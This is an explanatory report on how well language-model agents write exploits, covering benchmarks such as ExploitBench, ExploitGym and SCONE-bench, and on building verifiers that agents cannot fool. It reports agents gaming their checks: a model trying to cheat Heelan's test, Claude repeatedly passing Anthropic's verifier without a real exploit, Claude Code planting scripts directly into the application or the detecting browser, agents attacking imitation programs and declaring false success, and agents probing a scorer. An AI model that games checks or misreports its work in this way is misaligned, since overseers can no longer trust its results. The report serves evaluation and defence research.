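*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a January 2026 test of exploit writing by Sean Heelan, the researcher behind the o3 trial. He gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Nobody had published an exploit for the flaw, so the agents had none to copy. He set up six scenarios with different defences, restrictions and goals, such as opening a shell, writing a file or connecting to a remote server. GPT-5.2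 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits, all for the same flaw.

To test for a shell, Heelan's checking program waited for connections on a port, a numbered entry point for network traffic. It then ran QuickJS with the exploit and sent it a command to connect to that port. QuickJS normally can't start another program or use the network, so a connection showed that the exploit had opened a shell and the shell had run the command. Heise's *AI and Security*, a press account of the experiment, mentions that Heelan caught one of the models trying to cheat.

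Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30, and the agents solved most scenarios in less than an hour.

The hardest scenario required the exploit to write a particular text to a particular file. Heelan had removed all of QuickJS's functions for accessing files or the operating system, and a sandbox prevented the exploit from opening a shell. Other defences randomised the program's memory layout and restricted the order in which its code could run. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost nearer $150.

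Heelan cautions that the experiment doesn't prove the same agents could exploit a browser, because QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. The exploits also used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than defeating any defence in a new, general way. The complete exploits were still new, because nobody had known about the flaw, and Heelan had not seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario before.

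### An agent that can search and a check that needs no one

Heelan uses these results to argue that exploit writing is about to become industrialised, meaning that an organisation's output will depend on how many tokens it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He names two conditions for this. An agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires a place to experiment, suitable tools and enough skill for extra tokens to lead to progress. It also needs a verifier that is accurate and fast and involves no person. (A third consideration, whether the agent can finish its search before it touches the real target, matters mainly for other stages of an attack.)

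These are essentially the two halves of LLM-Modulo. Heelan considers exploit writing an ideal case because the environment is easy to build and the check is simple. As his scenarios became harder, the models kept finding solutions when given more tokens, and he ran out of budget before reaching the limit of their ability.

That is good evidence for one flaw in one small program. Heelan wanted to see how the models would do on V8 or Firefox, where the space to search is much larger. A test on Firefox followed within two months.

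### Firefox, from two exploits to 181

After Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox, Anthropic tested whether it could exploit them in a standalone version of the browser's JavaScript engine. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that ran each exploit in a fresh copy of the engine on a separate system. The exploit had to read a secret file from that system and write its contents to a file in a specified place. Scripts in this engine should not be able to do either. The researchers had to strengthen the verifier several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a real exploit.

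Anthropic ran the test about 350 times, varying the hints about which code to look at, and got two working exploits. The runs cost about $4,000 in total, or around $11 per run and $2,000 per exploit. Anthropic concluded that Claude was much better at finding these flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding them cost about a tenth as much. The researchers then analyzed one of the exploits by hand to confirm that it was genuine.

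The test environment lacked several of Firefox's defences, most importantly its sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over the part of the browser that displays a page. Anthropic says the browser's other layers of protection would have stopped these exploits. An attacker would have needed at least one more vulnerability to escape the sandbox.

Ben Asher and colleagues repeated the test with five other Claude models, and none succeeded. One of the five was Opus 4.5, which had solved four of Heelan's six QuickJS scenarios, so his caution about larger targets was justified. Both experiments had a fast automatic check, but on Firefox the older models lacked the skill to search for an exploit, and more attempts didn't make up for it.

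A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times in a rerun of the same test. In 29 more cases it gained control of a register, which is part of what the 2016 contest required. The 181 are successful attempts rather than separate flaws, since they outnumber all the reports Anthropic had sent to Mozilla. But the increase from 2 successes to 181 is far too large to be luck, and it came from a better model.

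### Sixteen steps instead of pass or fail

In May 2026, Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview on three benchmarks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that earlier public tests had become too easy for the model. One of the new benchmarks, *ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University, divides exploit writing into 16 steps, from running the faulty lines of code to running the attacker's own code. It checks each step automatically to measure how far an agent gets when it fails.

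The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8. The agent receives the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. Lee and Brumley limited turns because limiting time or money would favour fast or cheap models.

V8 has a sandbox separate from the browser's. It confines a web page's objects to one area of memory, so that an error there does not expose the rest of the process. Lee and Brumley left this sandbox on. For each of three models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws the model reached each stage on in at least one of three attempts.

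| Stage | How the grader checks it | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the code that the patch changed | A special build records which lines ran | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | The vulnerable and repaired builds behave differently, or a sanitizer reports a fault | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control of memory inside V8's sandbox | The exploit passes tests with random values | 35 | 13 | 12 |
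| Gained some access to memory outside the sandbox | The exploit finds or changes values placed there | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Chose the next instruction | The program jumps to a random address | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | That code makes a system call containing a random string | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws but exploited none, so a test that checked only for crashes would have scored it at about two thirds of Mythos Preview's level. GPT-5.5 reached the last stage on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's agent software instead of the benchmark's.

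The grader runs an exploit three times with fresh random values and memory layouts, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. This rules out exploits that rely on memorised addresses, but it also penalises unreliable ones. An exploit that works half the time passes 1 submission in 8, although it may still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The agent can resubmit without limit, which reduces the penalty.

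Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. It exploited 16 in a variant where the software showed models how many turns remained and prompted them to continue if they stopped early. Across both variants, Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws exploited. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results.

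For the final stage, Lee and Brumley accept only code that runs in the same thread as a web page's script, where a remote attacker would have to start. They decided against a flag because it shows only that the attacker somehow ran a program, possibly by a route that exists only in the test setup. Their check proves a more precise claim, but they acknowledge that it rejects some exploits that do run code, for instance by starting an existing program.

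ExploitBench leaves out the rest of the browser. Running code in V8 gives an attacker something like control of one tab, but the browser's outer sandbox still separates that tab from the computer. The patch also shows the agent where the flaw is, so the benchmark measures how well agents exploit n-days (already known flaws) and provides little evidence of how well they find unknown ones.

### ExploitGym with the defences off and on

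ExploitGym is broader, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Unlike ExploitBench, it supplies an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task, limited to two hours, with standard defences switched off. They then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Flags captured, defences off | Captured through the intended flaw | Still solved with defences on |
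|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The first two columns of figures differ because agents often captured the flag through a flaw other than the one they were given. Usually an agent came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one. In a few cases it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and looked for another, sometimes with a fuzzer. Either flaw would serve an attacker, but a captured flag alone is not enough evidence of how dangerous a particular flaw is.

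Wang and colleagues therefore had AI agents read the record of each successful run and judge which flaw it had used. On 58 runs that experts had also labelled, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both times naming the intended flaw when the agent had used another. Both judges reviewed most runs, and people settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge reviewed the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high. Mythos Preview also received an additional file of instructions, so its lead over GPT-5.5 may partly reflect that help.

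The defences stopped most of the exploits, but 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 still worked, as did 21 of GPT-5.5's 120. The larger numbers overstate the real-world danger, but many exploits worked despite the defences, including 11 kernel exploits.

The two-hour limit probably understates what the strongest model can do. When given six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes, at about 15 solved tasks. Extra tokens are worth buying only for a model that can use them, as Heelan's searchability condition implies. Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, partly because it often judged a flaw unexploitable and gave up early.

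Some of those judgements may have been right. ExploitGym has no reference solutions for many of its tasks, so nobody knows how many are possible, and a score of 100% may be unattainable. The benchmark contains no Windows, iOS or Android software. Wang and colleagues ran the models with the developers' safety filters switched off. When they restored OpenAI's standard filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools.

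### Counting stolen money

SCONE-bench, the third benchmark in Anthropic's May results, measures harm directly, as the amount of money an agent takes from smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. The agent must find a flaw in a contract and use it to take the money in a local simulation. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after every tested model's training data ended, so every task has a solution and the models are unlikely to have memorised it.

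Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, valued at the exchange rates on the days of the real attacks. The next best Claude model took about $20 million. Both figures are the best of eight attempts. With so few contracts, the totals depend heavily on how much money each one held, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference in skill. The simulation also leaves out anyone who might notice the theft and intervene.

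### The results of September 2026

By September, ExploitBench had become too easy. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newest flagship model, reports a score of 100% for Astra, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These scores combine the steps a model completed over five attempts at each flaw, and a model gets full marks for a flaw if any attempt ran the attacker's own code. A perfect score therefore means that Astra did this for all 41 flaws, whereas Mythos Preview had done so for 21 in May.

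OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because Astra may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that. The grader gave it full marks because the last check shows that the attacker's code ran, but not which flaw allowed it to run.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, according to the launch announcement. The drop from 100% suggests that memory helped on the older set. However, the newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI describes the new result as a rate of running code, without the credit for intermediate steps. During the test, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities,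 which it could not have memorised.

OpenAI reports that Astra scores 42.4% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 30.3%. Astra's lead over specialised models is smaller. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for approved defenders. Comparisons within one set of results are more reliable than comparisons across sets, because developers may run the benchmark under different conditions from Wang and colleagues.

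Developers have also reported attacks on targets with their outer defences in place. In April, Carlini and colleagues said Mythos Preview had combined four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when a browser opened a prepared file. It also went from an unprivileged account to full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards of the public version, which refuses to write exploits.

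Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found a memory error in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws Astra found may still be present in deployed systems. Outsiders therefore can't yet rerun the exploit and must rely on Irregular's word that it worked.

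## Flaws that cause no crash, and checks that can be fooled

A sanitizer can check almost any C program, because the rules it enforces come from the language. Many serious flaws instead break a rule specific to one application, and the program runs normally while someone exploits them. A hospital website may show a patient's file to anyone who has logged in, because a permission check is missing. A shop may pay the same refund twice. A program with a cryptographic mistake may encrypt and decrypt messages correctly but accept a forged signature. A forum may display a comment containing code that runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. This last flaw, called cross-site scripting or **XSS**, harms the forum's visitors and can leave its server undamaged.

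The evidence of such an attack can also look ordinary. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* that a login that bypasses the password check may look like any other login, and that a query that leaks database records may return a normal response. An automatic check needs a written rule for what the program should forbid. Developers often have such a rule in mind but never write it in a form a machine could test.

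### Another customer's invoice

Suppose Ana and Ben are customers of the same online shop. When Ana asks for her invoice, number 1041, the server checks that she has logged in, looks up the number and sends the page. When she asks for number 1042, which is Ben's, the server does the same, because the programmer forgot to compare the invoice's owner with the person asking. The server reports success and logs an ordinary request. A coverage-guided fuzzer that sent this request would discard it, since it causes no fault and reaches no new code.

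The missing rule might be:

if the server shows invoice *i* to user *u*, then *u* owns *i* or *u* works for the shop

Once someone has written down this rule, the pair (Ana, 1042) shows that the shop breaks it. A tester can create both accounts, put a random string in Ben's invoice, log in as Ana and search the server's reply for the string. The test takes a fraction of a second.

Writing the rule correctly takes more thought. If Ben's accountant is also allowed to open his invoices, the test will report a flaw where there is none. A rule about invoices also won't catch the shop revealing Ben's address on another page. A verifier can therefore apply the written rule correctly and still give the wrong result, because the rule doesn't match what the shop wants.

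### Four substitutes for a crash

Testers have four main ways to check for a forbidden effect that causes no crash.

| Substitute | How it can accept a false proof | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secret | The agent gets the secret by another route | Deciding what to protect and closing the other routes |
| Comparison of two implementations | They differ for a harmless reason | Obtaining a second implementation |
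| Test script for one flaw | The script looks for too weak a sign | Writing and reviewing a new script for every flaw |
| Second model as judge | Misleading output persuades the model | A model call for each verdict |

*Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for web applications that checks for eight effects. If the agent claims to have read a protected file, a checking program compares its answer with a random string planted in that file, which works like a flag. If it claims to have changed a database, the program inspects the record. If it claims to have bypassed a login, the program tests whether the agent's session token is valid. For attacks that make the target contact another machine, the program waits for that connection. The agent works on a separate machine, and network rules prevent it from making the connection itself.

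The eight effects are a general list of things that a web application should not allow, so the tester only has to choose which files and records to protect. Agents that received the public facts about 25 known flaws, but no exploit, proved 10 of them, including four that had no working public exploit before. The check would still miss a shop paying a refund twice unless someone had defined that change to the database as forbidden.

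Comparing implementations works well for cryptography because several libraries often follow the same public standard. If one library accepts a signature that another rejects, at least one of them is wrong, unless the standard allows either result. Agreement is only weak evidence that both are correct, because they may contain the same mistake.

Most applications have no second implementation, so testers compare the vulnerable version with the repaired one, as Lee and colleagues did for SEC-bench. Liu and colleagues note that this comparison is unreliable when a patch also makes unrelated changes. Testers also can't use it to confirm a newly discovered flaw until someone has written a patch.

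### Scripts that test for one flaw

The most flexible substitute is a new test for each flaw, and language models can write these tests. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that takes a public vulnerability entry, rebuilds the vulnerable program, writes an exploit and writes a script that checks whether the exploit worked. Language-model agents do this work, and other agents, called critics, review it.

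One of the flaws closely resembles the invoice example. Lunary, a web application, deleted a stored dataset for anyone who supplied its identifier, without checking who was asking. CVE-GENIE's script put a dataset into the real database, ran the exploit and checked whether the dataset had gone. It had to check the database because the server reported success even for a randomly generated identifier. The critic had rejected earlier scripts that used an imitation server. The whole reproduction cost $1.68 and took 20 minutes.

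Another case shows how a script can be too weak. Deeply nested input can make sqlparse, a Python library that reads database queries, stop with a RecursionError. The first script accepted any exploit program that exited with an error code and had "RecursionError" in its output, even if the program had just printed the word. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a script that confirmed the vulnerable version was installed, caught the error and checked that it came from sqlparse's code.

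CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77. The public advisories for 231 of the 428 contained no working example. The system used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, so newer models would probably do better.

CVE-GENIE reproduced 15 of 19 flaws in which a badly written text pattern can make a program hang, but only 2 of 9 in the category that covers the invoice example. The lack of an obvious symptom doesn't fully explain the difference, since the system also reproduced only 3 of 10 flaws in which a program uses freed memory, which sanitizers detect well. Presumably, building the program or finding the right input was difficult in those cases.

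The agents made other mistakes that a test script alone might not reveal. When they couldn't install a program, they sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that. They also installed the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one, or assumed without checking that a server had started. The critics caught many of these errors, but their feedback mostly helped with minor ones. An agent that had built an imitation usually still hadn't set up the real program after five rounds of criticism.

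Ullah and colleagues tested how much the critics helped, using 15 flaws that the full system reproduced reliably. Without critics, it correctly reproduced only 8. They report that false reproductions rose by 47%, or seven of the 15, so the system apparently declared success on the seven it got wrong. The critics also rejected some valid reproductions. Most of the 428 successes in the main experiment depend on the critics' judgement, because the researchers examined only 50 by hand.

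### When the exploit reports its own success

Liu and colleagues' system, Cve2PoC, reproduces vulnerabilities with two feedback loops. A planner reads the vulnerability's description and the source code and chooses a strategy. An executor then writes an exploit program and runs it. If the attempt fails, a third component scores the code and the strategy separately. It sends a promising strategy with faulty code back to the executor and a bad strategy to the planner. This keeps the system from repeatedly debugging an exploit that could never work.

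With the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python software. The best competing system reproduced 71.6% and 33.9% with the same model. Removing Cve2PoC's planner lowered its 82.9% result to 53.7%.

These success rates are less certain than they look because the system may count failed attacks as successes. It rejects programs that crash or run too long, then searches the output for a success message or other evidence. If the result is unclear, a language model judges it. But the system's own model writes the success message into the exploit program, which may print it even if the attack has failed.

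The same verifier decided which attempts counted towards the reported rates. Three security professionals later rated 100 of the successful exploits for readability, reusability and professionalism, but not for whether they worked. When Liu and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with simple keyword matching, the success rate fell from 82.9% to 75.2%. They attribute the drop to errors in keyword matching, but the language-model judge could also have produced the higher rate by being more lenient.

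*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this kind of error can be. It tested language models on 20 vulnerabilities in Java programs. To pass, an exploit program had to finish normally and print a success marker, and the prompt told the model that the program should print the marker only after checking for a real effect. In some runs, the program also had to reach a line that an analysis tool had identified as suspicious.

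Of 338 runs, 116 passed. Gezgin and colleagues then checked whether the code each exploit executed included the known location of the flaw. Only 65 exploits had reached it, so 44% of the apparent successes failed this stricter test. An exploit can also reach the flaw without triggering it.

For one of the suspicious lines, a program could satisfy the wording of the test without demonstrating a flaw. The vulnerability was an SQL injection, in which an outsider's text changes a database query. The analysis tool had traced that text to a line that only wrote a warning about SQL injection to a log. An exploit could reach that line and print the success marker without changing any query.

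An automatic check is therefore only as reliable as the test it runs. *Verify Before You Fix* (Gajjar, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model plans an attack on each suspected flaw and the system runs it in an isolated environment. It confirmed about 70% of the suspected flaws but rejected only about 60% of the false alarms. Acting on every confirmation would still waste effort on many harmless pieces of code.

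Results can be better when the model's task is narrower. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a system for smart contracts in which a language model adds checks to an exploit test, and the system runs the test to decide whether the flaw is real. Experts agreed with more than 98% of its confirmations on two sets of reports. A check can still test the wrong thing, and an exploit can redefine the functions it is supposed to attack. The system screens for such redefinitions before it runs an exploit, but it may miss subtle ones.

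A model that judges success directly is easier to mislead. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, reports an example from outside security. During training, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge model to accept failures as successes. The researchers stopped this by adding a separate check on the style of the answers, but other tricks could still fool a language-model judge.

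### Three ways to fool a browser

XSS should be easier to check than a faulty business rule, because a browser can report whether a script has run. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) found that this check worked badly with an agent that could read the application's code and run commands on its server. In their first experiments, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied the check in three ways without finding a flaw.

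The AI sometimes changed the application or its database directly, putting the script where no outside attacker could have put it. It also inserted the script straight into the browser that was supposed to detect the attack. In other cases the script ran under the wrong person's account. An administrator who is allowed to add code to a website isn't attacking it by doing so, and someone who runs a script only in their own browser harms nobody else.

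RECEIPT, the verifier that Lyu and colleagues built in response, has three requirements.

RECEIPT first checks that the script really runs. It opens the page in a real browser and waits for the script to call a special function with a random, single-use code. When the agent judged its own work, it often downloaded a page, found its own text there and declared success, even though a browser would not have run that text.

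The second is tamper resistance. The agent can freely explore one copy of the application, but RECEIPT tests the agent's proof on a fresh copy the agent can't change. The attacker's part of the proof runs in a separate container that can only send web requests to the application. The victim's part can contain only ordinary browser actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, so the agent can't use it to insert a script.

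The third requirement is a realistic attacker. Before the search, the researchers use the application's security documentation to decide who may attack and who must be the victim. RECEIPT gives each side only its own login details and changes the passwords of more privileged accounts, so any administrator password the agent found while exploring no longer works. An attacker may still gain extra privileges during the test, but only through a flaw in the application.

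### What each defence contributed

Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of these defences by running the same agent on 27 applications, adding one defence at a time, and checking how many of the accepted reports were real.

| Verifier | Accepted reports | Real flaws | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A browser detects the script | 111 | 10 | 9% |
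| + a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| + limits on what the proof may do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| + separate attacker and victim accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The browser check doubled the number of real flaws found but produced 101 false reports. An agent that judges its own work may wrongly decide that it has succeeded and stop. A rejection from the check makes it keep looking, but a check that the agent can manipulate also rewards it for fooling the check instead of finding real flaws.

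The extra defences eliminated the false reports without reducing the number of real flaws found. The differences between 10, 13 and 14 real flaws could be chance, since the agent doesn't behave identically every time, but the drop from 111 accepted reports to 14 is much too large to be chance.

Estimates of a model's ability can also depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating. Counting every report that passed the browser check would credit the agent with 111 flaws, 11 times the number it really found. With the full verifier, the same model would get credit for 14. In a related finding, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

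Lyu and colleagues also ran the full system on the latest versions of 50 popular web applications, with a limit of $20 in model fees for each. RECEIPT accepted 30 flaws, and the researchers confirmed all of them by hand. Twenty-four were previously unknown, and maintainers have acknowledged 12. When the same agent judged its own work, it reported 27 flaws, of which 10 were real. Only four of those 10 came with a proof that worked without repairs. Three conventional scanners found no real XSS flaws, partly because they couldn't get beyond the login or start pages of many applications.

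One of the new flaws, in the document-sharing program Docmost, shows why reading the code helped. Docmost let users upload a type of image that can contain scripts, and normally stopped browsers from running those scripts. The agent noticed that the profile-picture feature could display such a file without that protection. RECEIPT then confirmed that one user could upload the image and that its script ran in another person's browser.

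The perfect record applies only to the reports that RECEIPT accepted. In a separate test on 45 application versions with known XSS flaws, it confirmed the known flaw in 16, a different real flaw in another 6, and nothing in the remaining 23. Lyu and colleagues attribute these misses to the agent, which either failed to find the flaw or couldn't build a proof that RECEIPT would accept.

RECEIPT could also accept a false report if the researchers chose the wrong attacker, such as someone the application deliberately allows to add scripts. Lyu and colleagues think similar defences would work for other flaws with an observable effect, such as one that lets an attacker read a planted file. Each type of flaw would need its own definition of the attacker, the victim and the sign of success. Someone would still have to write down who may open Ben's invoice.

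## What a verifier adds to repeated attempts and to training

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in 2 of about 350 runs. A translator with that success rate would be useless, because someone would have to read every translation to find the correct ones. When a program checks the results, failed attempts use only computing time.

### The odds of at least one success

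Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance of at least one success. When *p* is small, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/*p* attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000. This is the same calculation used earlier for a fuzzer's chance of hitting a rare flaw.

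The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Those 300 attempts contain three successes on average, but someone who can't recognise them and has to pick at random still has only a 1% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either, because the right one appears too rarely.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with models that are now obsolete. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. For 98.4% of the problems, at least one answer was right. But majority voting and a second model that rated the answers picked a right answer for at most about 41% of the problems, hardly more than with 100 attempts.

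Repeated attempts helped much more in software, where tests could identify the successes. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs to repair, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price. A bug counted as fixed if the repair passed the benchmark's tests, but the AI Cyber Challenge showed how often wrong patches can pass tests.

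### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

A model's average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose it succeeds 2% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 1%, but 300 attempts at each task will solve only about half of the tasks, not the 95% expected if every task had a 1% success rate. To someone who doesn't know which tasks the model can solve, attempts at the same task look correlated. If the first hundred fail, the next hundred probably will too, because the task is probably one the model can't solve.

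Gains also slow down, as they did for Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, because the model solves the easy tasks first. Brown and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved often grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in attempts.

For some tasks *p* may be zero, and it is zero for any model if the task is to exploit a flaw that cannot be exploited. Brown and colleagues gave several Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming problems, and none of the models solved any. Ten thousand failures on a problem are consistent with any *p* below about 3 in 10,000, so success may still be possible, but further attempts are a poor use of compute.

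### When the verifier accepts false answers

Now suppose that the verifier makes mistakes. It accepts every true answer, but it also accepts a fraction *f* of the false ones. If *p* = 0.01, then 10,000 answers include 100 true ones and 9,900 false ones. With *f* = 0.02, the verifier accepts the 100 true answers and 198 false ones, so only 34% of what it accepts is true. With *f* = 0.0001, it accepts about one false answer, and 99% is true. In general, the share of accepted answers that are true is

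p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share true if *f* = 0.02 | Share true if *f* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 50% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly worthless for hard ones. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so more attempts produce more accepted answers without making each one more likely to be correct. If the task is impossible, every accepted answer is false, and enough attempts will almost certainly produce one.

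Rejecting true answers does much less harm. An agent whose verifier misses half of its successes needs about twice as many attempts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) tested how much false acceptances matter. The researchers had models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single unchecked attempts, so no number of retries could have brought those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

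Stroebl and colleagues also include a penalty for mistakes. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one loses *c*, then using an accepted program is worthwhile only when the share of accepted programs that are correct exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the accepted programs in the 34% example fall below it. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten even when computing was not counted, because the programs accepted later came mostly from harder tasks and were more often wrong. When the penalty was high, the best number of attempts for the weakest models was zero.

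Stroebl and colleagues contrast such tests with proof checkers, which never accept a false proof. A sanitizer is almost as reliable as a proof checker when it shows that an input breaks a memory rule, but only as reliable as a weak set of tests when it is used to show that the input reveals a serious vulnerability. *f* also rises if the agent can search for gaps in the check, as happened in the early RECEIPT experiments.

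### What a larger token budget buys

An agent can use its budget for separate attempts or for one long run. The formula for independent attempts applies only to separate attempts. A long run can do better, because the agent can change its approach after seeing an exploit fail.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the combined effect in a July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*. For about 8% of its short hacking tasks, agents succeeded only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the longest task that the best models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. That length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours.

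Results depend on the model as well as the number of tokens it can use. In an earlier study, AISI had seven models attack two simulated networks, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the larger network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, progress looked about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

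AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier, because medical answers differ from hacking in many other ways. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, rose by about 22% as the budget grew from 1 million to 5 million tokens, although an agent can't confirm most of those answers by running a program. Some of the gain in hacking may therefore come from longer reasoning. AISI still lists as an open question where extra computing reliably helps, and why.

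### Learning from the attempts that worked

A verifier can also improve the next model. The simplest method is to collect many attempts, keep those that pass the check and train a model to imitate them. If this works, it raises *p* itself, so each later attempt is more likely to succeed.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used flags to select training data. Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles in which a player breaks a small program or code to obtain a secret string, the flag. CTF-Dojo packages 658 of these challenges as working environments. Two open models solved 274 of them, partly with hints from solutions people had published. Zhuo and colleagues kept at most two successful runs per challenge, 486 in all, removed the hints and trained smaller models on those runs.

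The largest of these, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its success rate on 323 other challenges rose from 22.0% (about 71 challenges) to 31.9% (about 103). Half of the additional successes were on high-school-level puzzles. On 40 professional challenges, the number it solved rose from 2 to 7.

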